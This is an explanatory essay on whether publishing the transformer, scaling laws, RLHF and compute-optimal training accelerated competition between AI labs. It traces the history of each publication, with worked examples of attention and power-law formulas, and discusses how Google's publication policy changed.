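# Did publishing scaling laws and other training insights speed up the AI race?

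## What the dispute is about

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind published a handful of methods that nearly every large language model is now built on. OpenAI later made ChatGPT, and DeepMind is a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Competitors built on all of these methods. People who worry that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe disagree about the effect of publishing them. Some think it sped up a race between companies. Others think rival groups would have reached the same results within months anyway. Still others think publishing did speed things up but was still right.

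### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion. The parameters start out random. The developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Doing this over hundreds of billions of tokens is called pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training.

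Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Developers average this over a large body of text.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at

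C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with about 300 billion tokens, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula also shows the choice that a developer faces: the same budget buys a large model with little text or a smaller model with more. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute, and with one in hand the choice becomes a calculation. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, describes the resulting order of work. A company fixes the budget for its supercomputer and the length of the training run, calculates the model size and the amount of text that suit them best, and then trains until the text runs out. Splitting the budget so that loss comes out lowest is compute-optimal training.

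Pretraining alone produces a text predictor, which may continue a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on answers people wrote, then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers the second model rates highly.

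The five publications at issue are these:

- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design that almost all later language models use.
- January 2020: OpenAI publishes scaling laws for language models.
- January 2022: Google researchers publish chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.
- March 2022: OpenAI publishes its use of RLHF on GPT-3. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017.
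- March 2022: DeepMind publishes its work on compute-optimal training, which corrects OpenAI's figures of 2020.

The GPT-3 paper is not on the list, but it comes up constantly in the argument because its results made many people take the scaling laws seriously. According to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Scaling Laws*, OpenAI cited those laws as one reason for trying a model as large as GPT-3.

### Two meanings of acceleration

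A publication can make the world's most capable AI system arrive earlier than it otherwise would. It can also help other developers catch up with the leader without speeding up the leader's own progress. People who argue about "speeding up AI" often conflate these two effects.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) similarly distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. For instance, OpenAI's compute for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of that. The "performance effect" is that each developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level on the same budget. In their model, both effects occur together because they assume that every developer gets each improvement at the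 same time. That assumption fails when a leader has already been using an improvement privately.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose that what a lab can build depends on its effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and that effective compute doubles every year at every lab. Lab A has 100 units of compute and a secret method that makes training four times as efficient, so its effective compute is 400. Lab B has 50 units and no such method, so it is behind by a factor of eight, or three years. If A publishes the method, B's effective compute rises to 200 and B is one year behind. A's effective compute doesn't change, so the world first sees any given capability on the same date as before.

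Soon afterwards, a university group that trains no large models publishes a different trick that doubles efficiency. Both labs adopt it in the same week, which takes A to 800 and B to 400. B is still exactly one year behind A, but both labs are a year further along.

Real papers usually both help trailing labs catch up and advance the frontier. Catching up can also advance the frontier later, since a lab with a rival one year behind has more reason to hurry than a lab with a three-year lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes a military version of the problem in *Information Hazards*. Suppose a country can't keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. Inventing new generations faster then doesn't widen its lead, but pushes both countries towards more destructive weapons.

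### How a paper helps rivals

The most obvious way publishing could speed up the race is by giving rivals the method or the right settings, so that they need not search for them. How much this helps depends on what else they have. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates about BERT, a transformer model of 340 million parameters that Google had published the year before. According to the email, which became public as a court exhibit (Nadella and Scott (2019), in *Thoughts on OpenAI*), the published method had helped little. Microsoft had the template but still took about six months to train the model, because its infrastructure was not up to the job. Google had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it got a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Ben Cottier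 found much the same at a larger scale in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), a study of how other groups came to have models like GPT-3. Getting enough compute held them back most, followed by engineering expertise.

Rivals also learn from a paper which research direction works. A research group can pursue only a few of the projects it thinks of, and in 2020 most groups were still unsure how much larger models would help. One researcher told Cottier that several groups were training ever larger models before GPT-3, but "it wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient". Some risk-conscious researchers regarded the GPT-3 paper as more dangerous than the model itself because it showed rivals the value of scale, even though it contained few new techniques.

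The dispute also concerns the people who fund AI. Scott admitted in the same email that he had been "highly dismissive" while the leading labs competed at playing games. That changed when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Nadella replied, copying the finance chief, that the email explained why he wanted to "do this". Confino (2024) reported in Fortune that the exchange kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI, and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* traces the company's first billion dollars for OpenAI to it. The exchange does not isolate the effect of published papers, though, because Google's products were part of what alarmed Scott. Autocomplete in Gmail was getting "scarily good", and Google Search had jumped ten percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked.

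Publication also attracts talent, which OpenAI's founders had in mind from the start. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes" (Internal Tech Emails). The next month Musk asked for a result within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice (emails released in OpenAI 2024). Both wanted recruits for OpenAI, but rivals also gain, less directly, when papers draw people into the field who later change employers. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the scaling-laws paper, went on to co-found OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, but he had done the work and would have known the results whether or not OpenAI published them.

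A company that announces a result but withholds the method still gives rivals and their backers an existence proof, a demonstration that the research direction works. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible, as with a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try and to succeed. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would bring in $50 million if it worked. Managers who give it a one-in-ten chance expect $5 million back and turn it down. After a competitor shows that it can be done, they give it an eight-in-ten chance, expect $40 million and approve it, even though they have learned nothing about the method. Bostrom adds that conspicuous secrecy can strengthen the effect, because an adversary may infer that whatever someone is hiding must be valuable.

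GPT-3 was partly a case of this kind. OpenAI published a paper but withheld the model and the software used to train it. According to Cottier, excitement rose most when outsiders began posting what they could do with the model through OpenAI's online interface, some time after the paper came out. Cottier is very unsure whether that excitement changed what the leading labs did next.

### Would others have found it anyway?

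Conjecture, a London AI safety company, argues in its essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that such work does real damage. It reasons that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may go unused for a long time. It also argues that because progress builds on itself, a small early advance can bring a dangerous system much closer.

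The essay replied to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano had argued that it was increasingly certain that someone would have done RLHF, and that safety researchers are too few, and too little focused on speed, to account for much of total progress.

Defenders of publication can also accept that it sped up AI progress. They argue that seeing new capabilities early gives people more time to study them and prepare, and that holding back progress may cause it to arrive later in a jump. Christiano holds a version of this view as well, so the defences are compatible.

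Each of these positions rests on a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. The dispute is over counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier something happened than it would have without a given publication. Knowing that others would have found a result doesn't settle this, because they might have found it a week later or ten years later. In the comments on the RLHF essay, a critic reasoned that if others would have done the work anyway, doing it made no net difference. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot, and is the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering.

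The usual evidence that others were close is multiple discovery, in which several groups find the same thing independently at about the same time. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use it in *The future of AI is already written* to argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They cite Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for the telephone on the same day, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who first ran their jet engines about a month apart. Sutskever made a similar argument in an internal OpenAI email from July 2017, which OpenAI later released, writing that given enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". Luke Drago rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism* and thinks people can still influence which technologies come first.

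Whichever side is right in that dispute, the argument has a gap when applied to publication. Barnett and colleagues cite language models as another example of invention following promptly once the conditions are in place. Enough compute for a model like GPT-4 existed from around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is short in the history of technology but long for someone who wants time to make AI safe. A useful claim about speed therefore has to include an amount of time. Cottier, for example, estimates that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months ahead of expectations, though that estimate is for a model rather than a paper.

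The date matters because the effect of an early discovery can fade. Suppose both labs would have found the university's trick themselves four months later. For those four months they are further along than they would have been, and a capability that arrives in that time comes up to four months early. After that they are where they would have been anyway, so a capability due five years later comes no earlier. Conjecture's argument depends on the speedup lasting, which it will if the early gain brings, for example, new investment or a larger workforce. Christiano expects the speedup to fade for some kinds of progress, because easy improvements that people make now are no longer there to make later.

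The effect of publishing also depends on what the researchers would have done instead. If OpenAI had kept its scaling laws private, it could still have used them to plan GPT-3, and rivals would still have seen GPT-3. If it had never done the research, GPT-3 might have come later or been smaller. The dispute over RLHF was mostly about whether anyone should have done the research at all, and about the release of ChatGPT, so an estimate from that dispute of how much RLHF sped up the race is at best an upper bound on the effect of publishing the RLHF papers.

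## The transformer: Google publishes the architecture its rivals used

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) is the oldest of the five publications. It presented the transformer as a way to improve machine translation, and the other four publications all concern models that use the transformer. All eight authors did the work at Google. They wrote nothing about general-purpose AI, and came closest to the later argument about scale when they remarked that, as expected, bigger models did better.

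### How the design works

A language network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the standard version of the 2017 model). It then has to adjust each vector to fit the context. Jakob Uszkoreit (2017) illustrated this in *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the paper, with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The vector for "bank" should represent a riverside rather than a financial institution, but "river", the word that makes this clear, comes four words later.

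The leading translation systems of the time used recurrent neural networks, often a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time. At each token, it combines the token's vector with a hidden state, a running summary of the text so far, to produce the next hidden state. Information about "bank" reaches "river" only by passing through every step in between, and the more steps it passes through, the harder it is for the network to learn the connection.

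The transformer connects the two words directly, through an operation called self-attention:

1. From each token's vector, the network computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Training determines how it computes them.
2. To update "bank", the network compares the query for "bank" with the key of every token in the sentence. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It then divides the scores by a constant, because very large scores would make training hard.
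3. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The network takes the average of all the values, using those weights, and builds the new vector for "bank" from the result.

Suppose the scores are 2 for "river", 1 for "crossing" and 0 for "arrived", and ignore the other words. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights come to 67%, 24% and 9%. Two thirds of the average then comes from "river". For a whole text at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

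Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the number of entries in each key. The standard model runs eight of these operations side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. It then passes every vector through a small conventional network, and repeats the whole procedure over six layers. Averaging takes no account of word order, so the model also adds numbers to each vector that encode the token's position.

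None of this requires the network to finish one word before it starts the next. With a text of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent network has to take 1,000 steps in a row, and extra chips don't shorten the chain. A transformer layer updates all 1,000 tokens at the same time. During training the full text is already there, so the network can practise predicting every token at once, as long as a mask hides the later tokens from the earlier positions. (A finished model still writes one token at a time.)

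That suited graphics chips, which have thousands of units doing arithmetic side by side. Recurrent networks left much of that capacity unused, as a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023) explains. With transformers, developers could train much larger models on far more text in the same time, as pretraining came to require. But self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

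The gain was immediately clear in translation. On a standard English-to-German test, the smaller transformer from Vaswani and colleagues scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after 12 hours of training on eight chips. A convolutional model from Facebook had scored 25.2 with about three times as much training compute. The larger transformer scored 28.4 after three and a half days of training, more than two points above every earlier system.

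### Uptake, and what Google kept back

Google made the design easy to copy. It released the code as a library named Tensor2Tensor, and Uszkoreit told readers that they could train their own transformers with a few commands. In April 2017, OpenAI researchers had reported an LSTM language model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, but OpenAI's next major language model was a transformer.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters (largest version) |
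|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Original transformer | Google | 213 million |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

GPT-1 was smaller than the larger of Google's two translation models, so a shortage of hardware doesn't explain why GPT-1 took a year. OpenAI also had to work out how to use the new network, which it did by pretraining it on general text and then adapting it to particular tasks. After that, OpenAI's models changed much more in size than in design. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, already plotted scores in reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering against the number of parameters.

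Google kept publishing. It released the trained parameters of BERT in 2018 and of T5, which had up to 11 billion, in 2019. It also used language models in Search and Gmail, and Kevin Scott's 2019 email shows how much the results worried Microsoft. But Google held back its chatbots. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that staff had enjoyed talking to an internal system named Meena over lunch during the pandemic. A successor, LaMDA, followed in 2021. Google released nothing comparable to the public until Bard in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

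People disagree about why Google waited. Dean says that the models made too many factual errors for a search company and sometimes said offensive things, and that Google hadn't appreciated how useful they would be for tasks nobody brings to a search engine, such as drafting a note to the vet. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, likewise says the company chose to wait because LaMDA was not reliable enough, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Google had voiced similar concerns before ChatGPT came out. In an interview conducted four weeks before the release and carried by Fortune (2023), Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research executive, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls".

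At Google's antitrust trial, the US Justice Department argued that the company had held back the technology to protect its search monopoly, and pointed to how fast it moved once Microsoft had entered the market (Fortune, 2023). The department had a reason to argue this, since proof that Google had delayed progress would have helped to show harm to consumers. Former employees blame bureaucracy instead. Illia Polosukhin, one of the eight authors, told the Bloomberg columnist that Google doesn't move unless an idea is "a billion-dollar business".

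All of these accounts imply that Google could have moved faster. In the example of Labs A and B, the leader's paper helped only its rival, because the leader was already making full use of the method, whereas Google was not. The paper made the transformer available to OpenAI, a small company with no search business to protect, which developed it further and faster than Google did. So publication probably sped up progress at the frontier as well as narrowing Google's lead, at least between 2018 and 2022.

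### How close other groups were

How much publication advanced the frontier depends on when someone outside Google would have found the same design. Most of the parts were public by the spring of 2017, as the references in Vaswani and colleagues show. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, letting it draw on any word of the source sentence while producing each word of the translation. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata combined self-attention with an LSTM. The same year Ankur Parikh, Uszkoreit and two colleagues did without the recurrent network, though only for the narrower task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two more groups published work using self-attention between March and May 2017.

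Others were trying to remove the step-by-step bottleneck with convolutional networks, which process small windows of neighbouring words in parallel and stack layers to connect words that are further apart. DeepMind's convolutional translation model, ByteNet, dates from October 2016. Facebook's, ConvS2S, dates from May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, and was already close to the transformer. It trained in parallel, used attention between the source sentence and the translation, and encoded word positions. Its developers would have had to replace the convolutions with self-attention to get something like a transformer.

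Still, nobody else is known to have taken that step, so this was a near miss and not a multiple discovery. The case for a short delay is that the step was easy. The experiment needed eight chips for half a day, which many university groups could have managed. A rival with a cruder version would also have seen that it worked. When the Google team cut the eight parallel attention operations to one, the score on its development test fell by only 0.9 points, and a different way of encoding positions made almost no difference.

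On the other hand, attention had been public for almost three years, and the obvious experiment of removing the recurrent part had not been done. Uszkoreit sketched the idea on whiteboards around the office and met a lot of disbelief. Llion Jones, another co-author, told the Bloomberg columnist that it "sounded mad". This gives some support to Conjecture's claim that an idea can look obvious to one researcher and go unused for years. But Noam Shazeer recalls in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he overheard colleagues in the hallway proposing to replace LSTMs with attention, and joined in on the spot.

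A delay of six months to two years seems the most plausible guess. Facebook's model makes six months credible, and the three idle years make two years hard to rule out. Later systems would have been delayed less, because OpenAI and others would have kept scaling up LSTMs or convolutional networks in the meantime, with worse results for the same compute. Google would also have had trouble keeping the design secret. Polosukhin was already preparing to leave the company when the project started, and Aidan Gomez, another author, had come from the University of Toronto.

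### What openness cost Google and what it brought

Publishing was normal at Google in 2017. In 2004, Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat had published MapReduce, the system that let Google spread a calculation over thousands of unreliable machines. The London Review of Books (2025) finds it astonishing that the company gave away something so central to its business. Technology firms publish their methods to get feedback, attract talent and build a community around them. The transformer paper did very well at attracting talent and building a community. Other researchers had cited it more than 80,000 times by July 2023.

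Google also learned from OpenAI's publications. Its BERT team measured its model against GPT-1, which OpenAI had published four months before. When The Batch asked Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, where ever larger language models would lead, Shazeer began with what OpenAI had found in its papers. Years later, Patel asked Shazeer whether Google should have kept the design to itself. Shazeer replied that Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, and often saw it in what other companies were doing. Shazeer added that AI is "not a fixed pie", so rivals' gains need not be Google's losses. That is easier to say for someone who has done very well out of the field, but it fits the history. Google would not have known to guard the design before it recognised the design's value.

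Google's loss from publishing the transformer is hard to estimate. Patel estimated that other companies have built tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of market value on it, but Google would have had that market to itself only until someone else found the design. Google took almost six years to offer the public a chatbot, so an extra year or two of exclusive use would have been worth little to it.

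Google also lost all eight authors, who had left or were leaving by July 2023. Gomez's company, Cohere, sells AI software to businesses. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Essential AI, Uszkoreit a biotechnology company and Polosukhin a blockchain company. Fame from the paper must have helped them raise money, and Jones said it took five seconds to explain being on the team behind the T in ChatGPT. But it isn't clear that secrecy would have kept them. Shazeer left in 2021 out of frustration that Google was slow to turn LaMDA into a product, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.ai. Google got Shazeer back in 2024 through a licensing deal reported at $2.7 billion, but Shazeer left again in June 2026 for OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions*, notes that Shazeer has given no public reason. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for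 the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. The two departures cut Google's share price by more than 5%.

### Google closes up

ChatGPT led Google to end its old policy on publishing research. In February 2023 Dean told Google's researchers that OpenAI had kept up with them by reading their papers, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Slashdot (2023). From then on, they could publish AI research only after Google had had the chance to use it in products (Fox Business, *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*). In April 2023 Google merged its Brain team, which had done much of the transformer work, with DeepMind (Alba and Love, 2023).

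In February 2025 Dean told Patel that Google might not publish "super critical" techniques at all, would put others into products before deciding how much detail to give, and would publish the rest openly. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, which is different from protecting trade secrets and arguably worse for safety. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that a project like AlphaFold would no longer be released as readily.

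DeepMind may have lost researchers because of the restrictions. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Its share of all such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

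This is only a loose correlation. Over the same three years, DeepMind turned from open-ended science towards building Gemini, its main family of language models, and competitors began offering very high pay. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned poaching, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Two weeks earlier, Nolan had also described 60-hour weeks, repeated delays to a flagship model and a revolt over military contracts in the article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*. At least one safety researcher resigned over a Pentagon deal.

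Hiring and departures at other companies further weaken the link between secrecy and researchers leaving. Meta gave away the parameters of its main models for years, yet in 2025 it hired only three people for each one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic 22. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes in any detail how it trains its best models, and the largest share of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic.

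## Scaling laws: what was known before 2020 and what OpenAI's paper added

The transformer let developers train far larger models than before, but they still had no good way to predict how much better a larger model would be. In January 2020 OpenAI published formulas for predicting this for language models. Researchers elsewhere had been fitting similar curves since at least 1993, so how much OpenAI's paper sped anyone up depends on what it added to the earlier work and whether anyone outside OpenAI changed their plans because of it.

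### Learning curves at Bell Labs

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories needed three weeks to train one of their networks for reading handwritten digits, and they wanted to know beforehand whether a new design deserved the time. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, proposed training each candidate on part of the data and extrapolating. With l training examples, they modelled the error rates as

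test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α.

Test error is the error rate on examples the network wasn't trained on, a is the rate that both errors approach as the data grow, and b and α are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. The term b / l^α is a power law, so it shrinks by the same proportion whenever l grows tenfold, whether l started at a hundred or a million. The exponent α sets that proportion.

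Suppose a network gets 6% of new examples and 2% of its training examples wrong. Then a, the lowest test error it can reach, is the midpoint, 4%, and the network is two points above it. If α is 0.5, four times the data halves that gap, and test error falls to 5%.

Cortes and colleagues used short training runs to predict that a modified version of LeNet, a well-known network for recognizing digits, would make less than half as many errors as the original when trained on all 60,000 examples. The full training run took three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

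Later researchers seem to have largely overlooked this work. The Baidu group that used a very similar procedure 24 years later didn't cite it. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 1993 Paper* (2026) ranks it 12th, but a ranking from 2026 is weak evidence of attention in the 1990s.

### Baidu finds the pattern across fields

In December 2017, six months after the transformer paper, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu published a much larger study. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, cut each of their datasets into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. For every portion they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of new examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips. In every field they tried, error fell as a power law of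 the amount of data, though at very different rates:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | Share of images wrong | 0.309 | 51% |

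Better methods lowered the error but barely changed the exponent. When the Baidu researchers switched to a different training algorithm for the character model, loss fell by about 5% at every data size. Two quite different recurrent designs for predicting words also gave nearly the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that progress through new designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", whereas collecting data and adding compute carried less risk. They also suggested using the curves to work out how much compute a given accuracy would require and to guide chip design.

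That is close to the plan OpenAI followed. But a manager who read the paper in 2017 might well have concluded that language was a poor place to spend money. With an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss of a word model takes more than 30,000 times as much text, while halving the errors in speech recognition takes ten times as much data. The study also recorded only error rates, which didn't show what a language model with a lower loss would be able to do. And Baidu's language and translation models were all recurrent, so the results didn't cover transformers, which would soon replace them.

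Specialists did notice the study. Both groups that later fitted their own formulas described it as among the work closest to theirs. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier Baidu paper, "Deep Speech 2", which reported in 2016 that a speech system's errors fell as a power law as data was added. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later guided the scaling-laws project at OpenAI.

### A joint formula for model size and data

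Baidu's curves gave the error for the best model that the researchers could find at each data size. They gave no way to calculate what a particular model would do with a particular amount of data. In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied one. The group, based mainly at MIT, used a formula that for all but the smallest models and datasets amounts to

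error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c,

where n is the amount of training data and m the number of parameters. The first term is the price of too little data, the second the price of too small a model, and c is the error that neither can remove. If the first term is much larger than the second, a bigger model is a waste of money.

They fitted the formula separately to nine datasets, six of images and three of text, using at least 42 combinations of model size and amount of data for each. They then tested whether small runs could predict the errors of larger ones on a standard image dataset and a standard text dataset. Using only runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted those errors with an average discrepancy under 5%.

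One of their language models was a transformer, but it had at most 41 million parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Jonathan Rosenfeld's later account of the work, describes theorists who went on to look for a mathematical explanation of the power laws. Those theorists were a different audience from the people deciding how large a model to pay for.

### What OpenAI measured

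Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, took the same approach to transformers on a much larger scale. They trained models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and fitted a separate power law for each of three quantities:

| Quantity | Formula for loss | Range tested | Reduction from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 16% |
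| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | 20% |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | about a hundred-million-fold | 11% |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. N is the number of parameters in the model, excluding those that turn tokens into vectors. Each formula applies only when the other quantities don't limit the model's performance. The compute formula assumes that the developer allocates compute optimally.

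If a model has a loss of 3.0, ten times the compute multiplies that loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which gives 2.67. Another tenfold increase gives 2.38. The percentage gain is the same at every step but the cost grows tenfold, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This is an attractive investment only if small reductions in loss bring large improvements in what a model can do, and the formulas don't cover that relationship.

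A model's size affected its loss far more than its shape did. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Recurrent networks predicted tokens early in a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where a model can draw on more context.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Developers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. The formulas implied that they should instead train a bigger model and stop when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with stopping at 2% above, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of nearly three, meaning that a developer following the rule could match one that had almost three times as much compute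 but trained the old way.

As budgets grew, the rule put most of the money into size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. Baidu's results had pointed the other way. Its best word models grew more slowly than the data, so a model ten times larger went with about 28 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues found that five or six times as much was enough to keep a model ten times larger from overfitting, that is, from learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text. They noted the disagreement without resolving it. (The two groups were not measuring quite the same thing, but DeepMind's correction of 2022 also moved towards more text.)

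Researchers had already found power laws and fitted them to transformers before OpenAI's 2020 paper. The paper added compute as a separate variable, extended the range of model sizes to the largest OpenAI had then published, and gave a rule for allocating a compute budget. Rivals could have used all three additions, but the allocation rule was partly wrong.

Even the basic finding was discovered independently by more than one group. Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had completed their own work. If so, OpenAI had its results by September 2019, about four months before it published them. Writing up a large project could easily take that long, but the delay also gave OpenAI a head start.

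### Separating the paper from GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, four months after the scaling-laws paper. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Anyone who began that summer to believe larger models would perform better could have got the idea from the paper or from GPT-3, and most would have heard of GPT-3 first.

Readers in January had good reasons to hesitate. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why their formulas held, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them. The formulas also contradicted each other at large scales. Under the paper's rule for allocating compute, the amount of text grows so slowly that the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that transformers might reach their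 best performance there.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, about a third of that. For this much compute, the January formula gives a loss of 1.76, and the curve OpenAI fitted to the GPT-3 family gives 1.73. The two curves come from somewhat different text, so the match isn't a strict test. Still, a developer could now see that the trend continued far beyond the models in the January paper.

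The GPT-3 paper, published in May, included that second curve, so a rival who had missed the scaling-laws paper could have read much the same law from it. If OpenAI had withheld the January paper and changed nothing else, it would have kept the compute formula from competitors for about four months.

GPT-3 also had an ability that nobody had derived from the formulas. When a user put a few examples of a new task in the prompt, the model could often do the task without further training. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), knew of no one who had quantitatively predicted that this ability would appear at GPT-3's size. Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but that comparison mixes bits with natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. This modest fall came with a large change in what people could do with the model.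 Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth curves might hide changes of this kind, but they couldn't forecast which ones.

Even GPT-3 didn't persuade everyone. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalled "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on standard tests. In the essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic set out the enthusiasts' case, which began with the premise that loss would keep falling with more compute and data. The sceptic expected larger models to produce text that looked more like reasoning, but not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, a view consistent with every formula in Kaplan's paper.

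By Gwern's count, as of 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, no one besides OpenAI had published a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Microsoft had announced Turing-NLG in February 2020, too soon after the scaling-laws paper to have built it in response. So nine months after the paper came out, no rival had visibly acted on its formulas by building a larger model.

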